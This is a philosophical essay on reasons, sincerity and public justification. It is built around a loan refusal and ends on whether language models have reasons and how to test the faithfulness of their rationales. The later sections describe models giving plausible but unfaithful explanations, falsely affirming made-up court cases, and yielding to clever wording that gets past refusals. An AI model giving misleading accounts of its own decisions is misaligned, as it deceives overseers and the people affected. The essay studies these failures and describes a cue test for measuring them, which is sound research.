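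One can object that seeing the point of a stranger's ambition doesn't give me a reason to help with it. The argument may show only that other people can understand and assess my reasons, without settling how far those reasons bind them. That is enough for the loan case, because the refusal affects the applicant and he is entitled to ask for grounds he can assess. But the argument doesn't establish whether the grounds he gets are the ones the officer acted on.

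Rawls limits his own requirement to politics. Citizens normally enter their society by birth and leave it by death, they share political power as equals, and they will never all agree about religion or morality. He concludes that they owe one another a **duty of civility**. Officials and candidates for office fulfil it by acting from public reason and explaining their positions on fundamental questions in terms of the political conception of justice they find most reasonable. Ordinary citizens fulfil it by thinking about these questions as if they were legislators, and by holding officials to the same standard. The duty is moral, not legal, because a legal duty would conflict with freedom of speech. It does not apply to discussion in churches, universities or the media.

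A true and important consideration can fail this test. Estlund (2012) holds that a truth counts in political justification only if it is acceptable to all qualified points of view. If a particular religion were true, its truth might be an excellent objective reason to worship in a certain way, but a government could not cite it to justify making everyone do so. Rawls lets people bring religious arguments into political debate at any time, provided they later give sufficient political reasons for the same proposal. He thinks the Abolitionists and the civil rights movement met this condition because their religious doctrines supported basic constitutional values.

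### Arguing from someone else's premises

Rawls also allows people to argue from premises they don't hold, which he calls **conjecture**. The speaker starts from what she believes to be the listener's religious or moral doctrine and tries to show that it supports a reasonable political position. For example, an atheist might tell a devout opponent of religious toleration that, on his own view, God values only faith that people accept freely, so the state should not compel faith.

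Rawls requires the atheist to say openly that she does not assert these premises. Otherwise the listener will assume that she believes them. Once she has said this, she claims only that he has a reason to support toleration *given what he believes*, which is a claim about his subjective reasons. She doesn't claim that the premises are true or that they explain her own support for toleration.

The legal philosopher Micah Schwartzman has defended conjecture against the objections that it is insincere, that it is cultural imperialism, and that outsiders lack the authority to interpret someone else's doctrine. Being open about one's own views answers the first objection well but does little to answer the others. If the atheist has misunderstood the man's religion, her argument fails even if she was honest about her own views.

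### Must everyone have the same reason?

Conjecture allows a speaker to offer different people different reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether a law can rest entirely on reasons of this kind.

Jonathan Quong defends the *consensus* view. *Public Reason, Non-Public Reasons, and the Accessibility Requirement* (Tyndal 2019) describes it as the view that only public reasons can justify a law, and that a reason must be accessible to citizens through evaluative standards they share. Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier defend *convergence*, the view that a law is justified if each citizen has sufficient reason to accept it, even if no single reason appeals to everyone.

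A churchgoer might support a law that closes shops on Sundays because Sunday is holy, while a shop assistant might support it because it guarantees a day off. Supporters of convergence count both reasons toward justifying the law. Quong would set aside the holiness of Sunday and ask whether the value of a common day of rest, which everyone can assess, is enough to justify the law.

Convergence seems more permissive here, but it can also be stricter, because unshared reasons can count against a law as well as for it. Suppose a Jewish shopkeeper already closes on Saturdays for a religious reason, so he would lose a second day of trade every week under the law. The others don't share that reason, but on the convergence view it may give him sufficient reason to reject the law, and so may defeat the law.

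Convergence is attractive because it doesn't ask religious citizens to leave out the reasons that matter most to them. If everyone has sufficient reason to want a law, it is hard to see whom the law wrongs. Quong objects that convergence makes sincere justification difficult. If the shop assistant thinks there is nothing holy about Sunday, it would be hard for him to tell the churchgoer honestly that she has a good reason to support the law.

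Defenders of convergence can reply that a reason can be good from someone's own point of view even if others think it rests on a mistake. We can say that Bernie had a subjective reason to drink from his glass even though we know it contained petrol. This seems to explain why it makes sense for the churchgoer to support the law. It is less clear that the shop assistant has *justified* the law to her, because he may only have noticed that she will accept it.

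The choice of reasons also affects how much citizens can trust one another. *When Public Reason Fails Us* describes an assurance problem, in which people who want to act justly might all act unjustly because each is unsure that the others will do their part. Speaking in shared political terms could reassure them, but someone with no real commitment to the constitution can easily do that too. Explaining how one's own religion supports the constitution may be more informative. Rawls also made room for this, which he called *declaration*, and thought it would strengthen trust without replacing the shared justification. So the two sides can agree about much of what citizens should say to each other while disagreeing about what justifies the law.

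### Must the speaker mean it?

The least demanding standard for an offered reason is that it be sound. A stricter one also requires the speaker to believe it is sufficient. Robert Audi has defended a still stricter standard, under which people who advocate laws that restrict conduct must have an adequate secular reason, be willing to offer it, and be *motivated* by it.

Rawls's principle of legitimacy uses the middle standard. He says political power is exercised properly only when "we sincerely believe that the reasons we would offer" for it are sufficient, and we reasonably think other citizens might accept them. A legislator who votes for a clean water law to please a donor can meet this condition if she also believes that public health is reason enough. She doesn't meet Audi's standard unless public health is part of her motivation. She also seems to fall short of Rawls's ideal of officials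 who *act from* public reason.

The loan officer probably doesn't meet even the middle standard. She would have approved an applicant with the same income who lived across town, so she doesn't consistently treat that income as sufficient for refusing. If she knows this, her letter is insincere even as a statement about what justifies the refusal.

*Judicial Sincerity* (Schwartzman, 2008) defends a duty of sincerity for judges, which requires them not to give reasons they disbelieve. Candour would also require them to disclose what people would need to know about their thinking. Schwartzman bases the duty of sincerity on the value of legal and public justification. A court can send someone to prison or take their property, and its right to do so depends on having a justification. A judge who doesn't believe the reasons in her opinion is using that power without a justification she accepts.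 She is also harder to correct, because the lawyers on appeal will be arguing against a ground that wasn't the real one.

Kant's account of deception, which Korsgaard uses, supports this. A person who has been deceived can't consent to what is happening, because he doesn't know what it is. If the applicant reads the bank's letter and accepts the decision, he has accepted a refusal based on income, but he was refused for a different reason.

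On the opposing view, only the quality of the justification matters. A proof is no worse because the mathematician published it for money. Anyone can examine an argument, but motives are hard to establish, and a legislature with hundreds of members has no single motive. Striking down good laws because their supporters had bad motives would also harm the people those laws protect.

These arguments are strong for judging whether a law is good, but weaker for judging the person who defends it. In *Motive Matters*, Michael Neblo considers somebody who opposes affirmative action simply out of dislike for black people, and who would oppose it less, or not at all, without that dislike. This person might make exactly the same arguments as a fair-minded opponent. Neblo thinks we would still deny that they are taking part reasonably in public debate, since reasonable people are motivated by good reasons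 when they disagree and don't merely cite them.

Even if we set aside the speaker's character, sincerity matters because it makes a stated reason better evidence of a good decision. Suppose a loan file has ten entries, each with a 20 per cent chance of looking unfavourable even when the applicant is a good risk. If the entries are independent, the chance that at least one looks unfavourable is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. An officer who has already decided to refuse can therefore nearly always find something true to cite, whereas one who weighs all ten entries fairly would seldom refuse such an applicant. A true statement such as "you changed jobs recently" is therefore much better evidence of a good decision when it comes from the second officer.

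Sincerity matters more when the audience has less information of its own. Someone who thinks that only quality matters can rightly advise the manager to read the whole file and ignore the motive, but the applicant has only the letter.

### What a hypocrite has to give up

Jon Elster argues that public debate can constrain people even when they are insincere, an effect he calls "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". People who want something for selfish reasons usually can't say so in public, so they have to find an impartial argument, which may not support exactly what they wanted.

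Suppose a member of the bank's lending committee wants to stop lending to a poor district. She can't openly propose this, so she proposes a minimum income of 20,000 and talks about responsible lending. Of the 1,000 applicants from the poor district, 700 earn less than that, compared with 200 of the 1,000 applicants from across town.

| Rule | Excluded from the poor district | Excluded from across town |
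|---|---|---|
| No loans to the poor district | 1,000 | 0 |
| Minimum income of 20,000 | 700 | 200 |

Her motive hasn't changed, but 300 people from the poor district can now borrow and 200 people across town can't. The applicant with an income of 48,000 would be among the 300. Elster notes two pressures that produce results like this. An argument that matches the speaker's interests too perfectly will look suspicious, so she may have to settle for less than she wanted. She will also look opportunistic if she drops an argument when it stops suiting her.

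The effect depends on how closely the respectable criterion matches the one she can't mention. If she could find a rule that excluded 990 people from the poor district and five from across town, she could hide her motive and still get almost exactly the result she wanted. Publicity also has disadvantages. Elster compared the Federal Convention in Philadelphia, which met in secret in 1787, with the French assembly of 1789, which debated in front of spectators. James Madison later said secrecy had helped the delegates in Philadelphia, because they would have felt obliged to stick to positions they had taken in public.

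Robert Brandom's philosophy of language helps explain why an insincere argument can still bind someone. According to Brandom, to assert something is to take on a commitment, and giving a reason is a way of defending one's entitlement to such a commitment. Other people keep track of what each speaker is committed to, and they can challenge it. When the bank writes that it refused the man because he earns 18,000, it takes on several commitments:

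- **The income figure is correct.** His payslips can show that it isn't.
- **An income of 18,000 is enough to justify refusing a loan of this size.** If the bank lends to somebody else on that income, it has to identify a relevant difference.
- **A sufficiently higher income would remove this objection.** If he comes back with proof that he earns 48,000, the bank can't repeat the same reason.

None of this depends on what the officer believed, and a bank that decides by software takes on the same commitments when it sends the letter. *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate* (Chrisman, 2022) distinguishes *expressive sincerity*, roughly saying what one really thinks, from *discursive integrity*, roughly standing by the commitments one makes in speaking. Chrisman values both, but argues that attempts to improve political debate should not neglect discursive integrity.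 It is also easier to check, because others can compare what someone says and does on different occasions without having to find out what that person thinks.

But somebody has to make the comparison. The applicant sees one letter about one decision, and a single decision can't be inconsistent with itself.

### Criteria that change with the candidate

*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six experiments on gender and racial bias in hiring and university admissions. The bias favoured people's own group in some experiments and another group in others. People justified their biased choices by exaggerating the importance of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had, which made them appear unbiased to others and to themselves.

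In this kind of experiment, some participants choose between a man with more education and a woman with more experience, while for others the qualifications are swapped. Bias Interrupters' *Identifying Bias in Hiring Guide* (2022), a summary of such research for employers, reports that people tended to choose the man in both situations and cited whichever qualification he had more of as their reason.

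Invented figures show why the swap is needed. Suppose 100 people see the better-educated man and 65 choose him, citing education. By itself, this suggests only that most of them value education. If that explains their choices, then about 65 of another 100 people who see the qualifications reversed should choose the better-educated woman, leaving 35 for the man. If 65 choose the man again and cite his experience, that is 30 more than expected. Ignoring chance differences between the groups, gender must have tipped at least 30 of the 200 choices towards the man. We can't tell which choices, because anyone who cited education or experience might really have cared about it.

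Each explanation therefore looks fine by itself and may be sound, since education and experience are both good reasons to hire someone. The pattern appears only when we compare people who saw different versions, and an employer who fills one vacancy never makes that comparison.

In *Constructed Criteria*, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen found a similar pattern in three experiments and tested a remedy. In one experiment, described in Management-Issues' *Moving goal posts and gender discrimination*, participants chose a police chief from applicants who had either more experience on the street or a better education. Participants changed their view of what the job required to fit the strengths the man happened to have, rather than seeing different strengths in the male and female applicants. Cohen added that those who felt most certain of their own objectivity were the most biased.

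Having participants commit to their hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender eliminated the discrimination. This is good evidence that adjusting the criteria helped cause the biased choices and didn't just explain them afterwards. It also fits Brandom's account, because people who have already said what counts as a qualification can't easily change it when they see who has it. But committing in advance can't help if the criteria are biased to begin with, as they would be if the bank wrote down that applicants must live across town.

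### Two court cases

American courts hold government agencies to the reasons they give. The leading case began in 1937, when the Federal Water Service Corporation, which owned utility companies, submitted a reorganisation plan to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). While the SEC considered this and later plans, the company's managers bought about 8 per cent of its preferred shares. Under the fourth plan, these would have become more than 10 per cent of the new company's common stock. The SEC agreed that the managers had acted honestly and openly and had paid a fair price. But it required them to give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4 per cent interest because, it said, principles already established by the courts prohibited such purchases.

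In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court found that the courts had established no such principle. The SEC then defended its order on a different ground, arguing that managers have special power over the timing and course of a reorganisation and that its own long experience justified a strict rule. The Court accepted that Congress had given the SEC broad powers to protect investors. But the SEC had not relied on this new argument when it made the order, so the Court judged the order on its original ground and sent the case back.

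The Court treats lower courts differently from agencies. If a lower court reaches the right result for the wrong reason, a higher court can affirm it, because returning the case would waste time. A higher court can supply the correct legal reason, but it can't make a policy judgement that Congress has assigned to an agency. The *Chenery* rule is about who has the authority to decide, and it doesn't require any inquiry into hidden motives. The SEC had apparently given its real reason, which was unsound, and nobody had shown that it was concealing another.

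The SEC reconsidered the case, gave a new rationale and reached the same result. This time it won, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947). The rule about stated grounds can't settle whether the SEC had merely written a better justification for a decision it had already made, or had now made the judgement Congress wanted it to make and would have to stand by it in later cases.

Motive was central in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. He said that the Justice Department had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. According to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court held that adding the question violated neither the Constitution's census clause nor the Census Act.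 Gibson Dunn's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a law firm's summary, describes Ross's rationale as "reasonable and reasonably explained", so it passed as a justification.

Ross's stated reason failed as a report of why he had acted. The Court, in the opinion quoted in Steptoe's *Supreme Court Agrees with Judge Furman That Census Citizenship Question Was Added*, noted that Commerce had gone "to great lengths" to obtain the request from the Justice Department or any other willing agency. Voting rights enforcement was the only reason Ross gave, and it seemed "to have been contrived". The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as writing that agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions", because judicial review would otherwise be an "empty ritual".

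The ruling does not require officials to disclose every motive. The Court contrasted Ross's decision with a typical case, in which an agency may have both stated and unstated reasons. An official partly moved by the reason she gives would probably pass this test, even if she also hopes to please her party. The Court also split 5–4 and relied on unusually clear evidence about how the decision was made.

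The case went back to the Commerce Department, as *Chenery* had gone back to the SEC, but the 2020 census went ahead without the question. The Congressional Research Service (2019) concluded that this probably made the remaining lawsuits moot. In principle, Ross could have tried again with a different rationale, but the courts would have had good reason to question its origin after seeing how he had arrived at the first.

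## Whether an AI system can have reasons of its own

The Supreme Court did not believe Wilbur Ross's stated reason for adding the census question, but nobody doubted that he had some reason. Suppose the bank replaces its loan officer with a language model, which recommends a refusal and cites low income. Something caused that output, but it is less obvious that the model recommended refusal *for* a reason.

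### The loan case without the officer

The file still shows the mistyped 18,000, and the postcode still decides the result. The man's true income of 48,000 still favours lending, because objective reasons are facts about him and not about whoever decides. Subjective and public reasons are harder to apply to an AI system.

| Kind of reason | With the loan officer | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
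| Objective | He earns 48,000 | The same fact |
| Subjective | He earns 18,000, as she believes | He earns 18,000, if the model represents this as true |
| Explanatory | His postcode, and causes such as who was on duty | Any feature of the input, the weights or the training that produced the refusal |
| Motivating | His postcode, if she refused in the light of it | Disputed |
| Public | The letter citing low income | The text shown to a reader |

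A network's weights, its adjustable numbers, add many explanatory reasons, as a story in *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) shows. A bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. When she asks why, the bank shows her a diagram of 10 layers of 128 artificial neurons with about 150,000 weighted connections, along with the input, a list of about 100,000 numbers. It also explains that the programmers trained the network on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those of human assessors. All of this helps to explain the 550. If those assessors had marked down applicants from certain districts, that would probably help to explain it too. With a language model, chance is another explanatory reason, because the model usually picks each piece of text partly at random and might recommend approval on a second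 run.

Lucie finds none of this helpful. She points to one neuron's output, 13,483, and asks what it has to do with her creditworthiness. Then she asks whether she lost points for her low income, for some late card payments in her early twenties, or for following fans of French film on Twitter. The bank can find each item in the input but can't tell her how it affected the score.

Her questions raise the issue of what kind of reason an explanation of an AI system should give. The bank has told her what caused the decision, but she wants to know the considerations, meaning the things about her that counted for or against the loan. Such an explanation assumes that something inside the system is *about* her income.

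### Whether the numbers are about anything

A system without a view of the situation has no subjective reasons. Defining subjective reasons by evidence instead of belief only slightly reduces this problem. The recorded income of 18,000 supports refusal, but a filing cabinet that holds the same file has no reason to refuse anyone. To have such a reason, the model would have to use the figure in a way that amounts to treating it as the man's income.

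Cappelen and Dever think that what an AI system's states mean depends on things outside the system. They start by suggesting that SmartCredit's output concerns credit risk because of its causal history. With different training data, the same initial network could have learned to evaluate people's political affiliation or predict their favourite films.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, looks instead at how a system gets its answers right. Choi replies to John Searle, who imagined a man who knows no Chinese following a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols so well that his written answers pass for a native speaker's. Searle concluded that following rules for symbols is not enough for meaning. Choi points out that people could ask the man to multiply any two numbers, and no finite book can list every answer, so the book must contain a general method.

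Choi measures the difference by dividing the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of its description. A table of the 100 single-digit products takes about 700 bits, so its ratio is log₂(100)/700, or about 0.01, and larger tables have lower ratios. A multiplication procedure stays the same length however long the numbers get, so its ratio grows without limit. On Choi's definition, such a system *knows* its domain. Choi argues that where correctness can be specified, meaning is just a matter of choosing and ordering operations to give correct outputs.

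We can easily specify what makes a calculation of monthly repayments correct, but not what makes it correct to refuse somebody a loan. Choi's argument is therefore more promising for content about income than for content about what favours refusal. Content about income may be enough for a subjective reason, since the standard definition doesn't require the agent to have opinions about reasons. If the model's handling of "18,000" amounts to believing that the man earns 18,000, the model has a subjective reason to refuse him, though this doesn't show that it acts on that reason.

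### The two roles of a chain of thought

Before recommending refusal, the model might write that 18,000 a year is 1,500 a month, and that repayments of 600 and rent of 800 would leave only 100. These figures become part of its input, so if it had written 4,000 a month instead of 1,500, it might have recommended the loan. In this way, the chain of thought resembles calculations on the officer's notepad. But a manager or the applicant may also read it as the grounds for the decision, which makes it resemble the officer's letter too.

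A model's abbreviated notes might carry a calculation from step to step but mean nothing to a reader, while a clear paragraph about affordability might satisfy the manager without affecting the answer. Even when the written calculation does affect the answer, the model still uses the rest of the file, including the postcode, to compute its recommendation. The postcode may also have shaped the notes, perhaps by leading the model to assume a high rent. So a chain of thought can help cause the answer and still be a misleading account of why the model gave it.

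An explanation that comes after the answer can't have helped to produce it. However, Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, notes that if someone asks for both in one message, the request for an explanation can affect the answer. Asking for an explanation might therefore improve a decision even if the explanation doesn't describe how the model reached it.

Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that a language model's reasoning does not really constrain its conclusion, because the same process generates both. This doesn't follow. A person doing long division produces the working and the answer by one process, and the working constrains the answer because each step uses the one before. Experiments are needed to find out whether a model's steps also build on each other in this way, and the result could differ from task to task.

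A chain of thought can also affect the answer without stating the model's reason for it. Davidson's climber lost his grip because of a thought that gave him a reason to let go, but he did not let go for that reason. Similarly, the gloomy tone of the model's notes might make refusal more likely, regardless of what the model wrote in them about rent.

### The case for motivating reasons

A model has a motivating reason only if it refuses in the light of some consideration. Some philosophers think this is possible on a suitably modest understanding of "in the light of". Their argument goes roughly as follows:

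1. A motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in producing an act, by counting for or against it in the agent's processing. The information may be false, and the agent need not be aware of relying on it.
2. A decision system that works produces its recommendations systematically from information in its input.
3. Some of that information counts for or against a recommendation.
4. So that information can be the system's motivating reason.

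The argument depends mostly on its first step. If awareness is unnecessary, the postcode is a motivating reason even for an officer who never noticed its influence, and motivating reasons differ much less from other causes. Defenders can still distinguish information from causes such as a random draw or a hardware fault. But they have to give up the idea, natural when applied to people, that someone's reason is a consideration she has at least registered.

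Another argument, from Schmidt, Baum and colleagues in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, starts from the premise that people use these systems because they perform well. It concludes that it can be right to explain a system's output by its reasons and reasoning. One way to connect the premise to the conclusion is that a system can hardly give good advice about a wide range of loan applicants by luck. It must be sensitive to the facts that make loans good or bad, and citing those facts explains its success in a way that a list of weights does not. Capraru argued in a similar way that people's reasons cause their actions.

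A system can also work well by using a substitute for the relevant facts. If people in the poorer district default more often, a model could predict repayment fairly well from postcodes, although an address doesn't make anyone unable to pay. Smoke alarms work well too, and few people would say that an alarm has a reason to ring. Perhaps the difference is that an alarm responds to one thing in one way, while a loan model combines many facts whose importance varies with the rest of the applicant's file. If so, having reasons is a matter of degree, and we can't tell from good performance how complex a system's responses must be for it to have them.

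There are also practical obstacles, since the processing inside a network may contain nothing like the weighing of reasons, or may be too complicated for anyone to follow. Defenders reply that explanations of human action simplify too, and that we can approximate a complicated system with a simpler one. LIME, a widely used method in explainable AI (the field that tries to show what a system's outputs depend on), fits a simple model that behaves like the original on inputs close to a given input. This is useful, but it has the same limit as guessing why someone hoovered early in the morning, because two systems can agree about every nearby file and reach their recommendations in different ways.

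### What a human reviewer needs to know

Defenders of reason explanations also argue that people need them. Suppose the bank keeps the officer and uses the model only to advise her. She is inclined to lend to an applicant, but the model recommends refusal without giving grounds. It may have detected a pattern she missed, or it may be wrong, and she can't tell which. Whatever she does will be partly arbitrary. If she follows the advice and it depended on the applicant's postcode, she treats him unfairly but has no way of knowing it, so it is hard to blame her.

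To settle the disagreement, she has to find out whether she and the system differ about the facts or about what the facts count for. Take the deposit that turned out to be borrowed, and imagine two scoring systems that approve anyone with at least 55 points:

| | No deposit | Deposit from savings | Deposit from borrowed money |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| System B | 50 | 60 | 40 |

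Both systems give a man with a borrowed deposit the same explanation, that he would have got the loan if the money had been his own. But in System A, the borrowing only cancels the benefit of the deposit, while in System B it also counts against him. The officer might agree with the first treatment and not the second. If the explanation gave the role of each fact, she could see which treatment the system used, and it would also answer Lucie.

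This is a good argument for explaining recommendations in terms of considerations. It doesn't show that either system acts for reasons, because we can find the roles just by comparing scores.

### Graff's objection

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects the view of Zerilli and of Baum and colleagues that explainable AI methods reveal a system's reasons. Graff considers the two main families of theories about reason explanations and argues that neither fits them.

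On causal theories, reasons explain an act through the agent's causal states or dispositions. Someone who acts for a reason also treats the consideration as favouring the act, which is a *normative* attitude. Graff finds it unclear how the causal states of an opaque model could amount to such an attitude. Supporters of the functional view will answer that treating something as favouring an act just is having a state that plays the right role. They can add that dogs respond to reasons without making judgements about them. So the attitude can't be a judgement, and Graff's side needs to explain what else a dog has that the model lacks.

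Interpretative theories hold that a reason explanation shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. According to Graff, anyone who offers such an explanation should be able to answer accurately when asked why the consideration mattered to the decision-maker, and must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. The officer can explain that low income mattered to her because the man might fall behind with his payments, and she doesn't want this to happen. LIME could show that his income lowered the score, but not why that should matter to the system. A dog clearly cares about being fed, but the concern with bad debts is the bank's, and it isn't clear that the model shares it.

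Unlike the systems these methods usually explain, a language model will write an answer to each of these further questions. But the answers have to be accurate, and the model's ability to produce them isn't evidence that they are. Graff concludes that causal explanations suit these systems better than talk of reasons, which could lead people to rely on the systems too much. For instance, a manager who hears that the model "refused on grounds of affordability" might assume that it would have taken account of a payslip in the file.

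### Can a system that optimises respond to norms?

Sarma argues for a stronger conclusion about language models that developers have trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this kind of training, people rank a model's outputs, a second network learns to predict the rankings as a single score, and the developers adjust the model to raise its expected score. Sarma's argument has five steps:

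1. A system governed by norms must treat some limits as absolute, and not as costs to set against benefits.
2. It must be able to stop when it is about to cross such a limit, even if going on would score highest.
3. Training on a single score gives every limit a price. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points' worth of user satisfaction.
4. A system that maximises a score always continues to the best-scoring output, and never stops because continuing is forbidden.
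5. So a system trained in this way cannot be governed by norms.

Sarma thinks the ability to stop can't depend on more reasoning. A monitor that checks whether the system's processing has gone wrong relies on the same processing, so it would need another monitor to check it, and so on without end. Something must interrupt the processing directly, as pain makes us pull a hand off a stove. External safety filters don't give the system this ability, because they manage it from outside. Sarma says the same of GRACE, which governs an AI system with a version of Horty's logic.

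People are also products of optimisation, since natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants. Sarma replies that selection produced creatures that follow their own internal workings without calculating their reproductive success. But someone defending language models can give the same reply. Developers use the score to adjust the weights during training. The finished model can write a letter without computing that score, so what its weights do is a separate question from what training rewarded.

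Sarma also points out that clever wording can get models to produce what they normally refuse, which suggests that their limits are negotiable. People give way under pressure too, but Sarma says that a person who does so still has the capacity to stop, while the model never had it. However, Sarma allows that outside observation can show that this capacity is absent but not that it is present. It is then unclear why lapses should count as evidence that models lack the capacity but not that people do.

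Even if the argument succeeded, many reasons would be unaffected. Most reasons are pro tanto, and responding to them consists in weighing them against each other, as when the officer weighs a good income against heavy debts. A system that would trade any of its values for enough of something else could still do that. It would have trouble with exclusionary reasons, such as a promise to ignore student debt no matter how much considering it would help.

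### Standing in a human practice

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that when people exchange text with a language model, only the people give reasons. Giving a reason means taking on a commitment that others can challenge, as Brandom held. People judge whether the output is correct and answer for the consequences, and an output that nobody reads has no standing. On this view, reason-giver is a position created by a human practice, like that of a witness in court. Fenoglio therefore thinks it is a mistake to look for reason-giving inside the machine, and greater capability would not make a system a reason-giver. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems this position.

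Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, also starts from Brandom but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Marchettoni treats the exchange of reasons as a game with rules, and would admit any AI system that is able to play it, however complex its network is. If the applicant sends his payslips, and the model withdraws its claim about his income and changes its recommendation, Marchettoni would count this as the right sort of evidence that the model can play the game. Fenoglio would say that the model has produced the words of a retraction, but that the bank must honour it.

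The bank's own position gives some support to each side. A company doesn't need a mind for us to hold it to its letters, so standing can come from a practice. But we hold companies to their word because they can pay compensation or lose their licence, and at present nothing comparable happens to a model. Standing would also not settle what caused the model's decisions. Even if the law let it sign refusals in its own name, the postcode could still have produced them.

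### Explaining without seeing the mechanism

In 2023, lawyers in New York submitted a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that they were. Sarkar uses the episode to show the danger of treating a model's statements about its output as more reliable than the output. When someone asks for an explanation, the model runs again and predicts more text. It has no access to the training data, weights or internal activity behind its first answer, so Sarkar concludes that the new text can't reflect them. He calls these explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

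People don't describe their own mechanisms either. When the officer explains a refusal, she doesn't mention her neurons, and we don't expect her to. Sarkar accepts that human explanations are rarely about mechanism and still serve everyday needs, for example by contrasting what happened with what might have happened. If such explanations are good enough from people, it seems unfair to demand more from a model.

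This reply changes what a good explanation is about, but the explanation still has to be true. "He would have got the loan if he had earned 48,000" doesn't mention weights or neurons, but it is false in the loan case. The postcode is as much an everyday fact as the income, so leaving it out is a fault by the standard we apply to people.

We also cannot rule out that a model's explanation is accurate. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects could be right about themselves by applying a sensible theory, without observing anything, and a model might be right in the same way. Fenoglio describes work in which Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal activity and measured how this affected the models' reports about their own states. Lindsey found limited, highly unreliable introspective awareness. This is some evidence that a model can explain itself accurately, but it gives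 the applicant no reason to trust the letter.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes a related argument that simplified reasons should be enough from AI because human decisions are just as opaque. The title refers to a difference in how stated reasons affect later conduct. Once the officer has written that 18,000 is too little, she may feel bound to refuse the next person who earns that amount, which makes her statement a better guide to her conduct. A model's chain of thought can affect the rest of the same answer in a somewhat similar way, but its letter doesn't affect how it handles the next file unless someone includes the letter in the input or uses it in training.

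### Which checks depend on the answer

Much of the checking can be done without settling any of this. The manager can change the postcode and see whether the recommendation changes, or alter a figure in the chain of thought and see whether the conclusion follows. Researchers can look for the internal activity through which the postcode influenced the recommendation. These checks concern explanatory reasons, which the model has on any view. Whether its stated grounds are sound and whether the bank must stand by them are also separate questions from whether the model has reasons of its own.

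The dispute affects what kind of failure we can say a check has revealed. Suppose the postcode changes the recommendation but the model never mentions the postcode. Sandis's defence was available to the officer, who may have truthfully reported the consideration she acted on. That defence applies to the model only if it acts on considerations at all. Otherwise its text is just an incomplete account of causes. Tracing the computation might show that the postcode lowered an internal estimate of what the man could afford, and that this estimate led to the refusal. Calling the estimate the model's *reason* would still require answering Graff, and calling the omission a lie would also require showing that the model believed one thing and meant to convey another.

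## Testing a rationale by changing the input or the reasoning text

Suppose the loan model recommends refusal and writes that the man's income leaves too little after rent. This rationale is plausible, because any bank would consider what an applicant can afford. But it isn't faithful if his postcode produced the recommendation. "He lives in the wrong district" would then be faithful, though few readers would find it a sensible reason to refuse a loan.

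*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that developers who make explanations more plausible for user-friendly products may make them less faithful. Training on human ratings could have this effect, because raters see the text but not the computation behind it, and so may reward a persuasive rationalisation as much as an accurate report.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) discusses models that explain people's choices, but one of its points applies equally to a model's account of its own output. Suppose one program predicts a choice, and a second program, given the choice but not how it was produced, writes a persuasive story about it. If this pair could pass a test, the test doesn't measure faithfulness. The pair could pass a test in which readers rate how convincing the stories are, so researchers instead change the input or the reasoning text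 and observe the effect on the output.

### The cue test, step by step

The cue test compares a model's answers to a question with and without an added feature. With four-option multiple-choice questions, it works as follows:

1. Ask the question and record the answer.
2. Add a cue that points to a different option, such as a sentence reporting that a professor favours C, and ask again.
3. Keep the question only if the model switches to the option the cue points to.
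4. Count how many of the rationales for these switched answers acknowledge the cue.

The result is a simple fraction:

> mention rate = rationales that acknowledge the cue ÷ answers that switched to the cued option

Step 3 matters because there is no influence to mention when the cue didn't affect the answer. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 questions, 300 answers switch to the cued option, and the rationales for 81 of those answers mention the cue. The mention rate is 81/300, or 27 per cent.

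Some of the 300 answers would have changed anyway, because models usually choose their words partly at random. The rationales for those answers have nothing to disclose, so including them makes the model look less faithful than it is. To estimate how many there are, the researcher can look at switches the cue did not encourage. Apart from the original answer and the cued option, each question has two other options. Suppose 60 answers switched to one of those. If a chance switch is equally likely to land on any of the three alternatives, about 30 landed on the cued option by chance, and the cue caused the other 270 switches. Writing *m* for the rationales that acknowledge the cue, *s* for the switches to the cued option and *u* for the switches to the other two options:

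> corrected rate = *m* ÷ (*s* − *u*/2) = 81 ÷ (300 − 30) = 30 per cent

The correction is small here because the cue was strong. If only 60 answers had switched to the cued option and another 60 to the uncued ones, half of the switches to the cued option would have been due to chance. If 15 of those 60 answers had acknowledged the cue, the uncorrected rate would be 25 per cent and the corrected rate 50 per cent.

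The formula assumes that chance switches are spread evenly across the other options and that the rationales for those switches never cite the cue as a reason. Some wrong options are usually more plausible than others, so asking each question twice without the cue and counting how often the second answer is the one the cue would have favoured gives a better estimate. Adding a sentence to a question can also change the answer, whatever the sentence says. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length would show how often that happens.

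### Changing only the postcode

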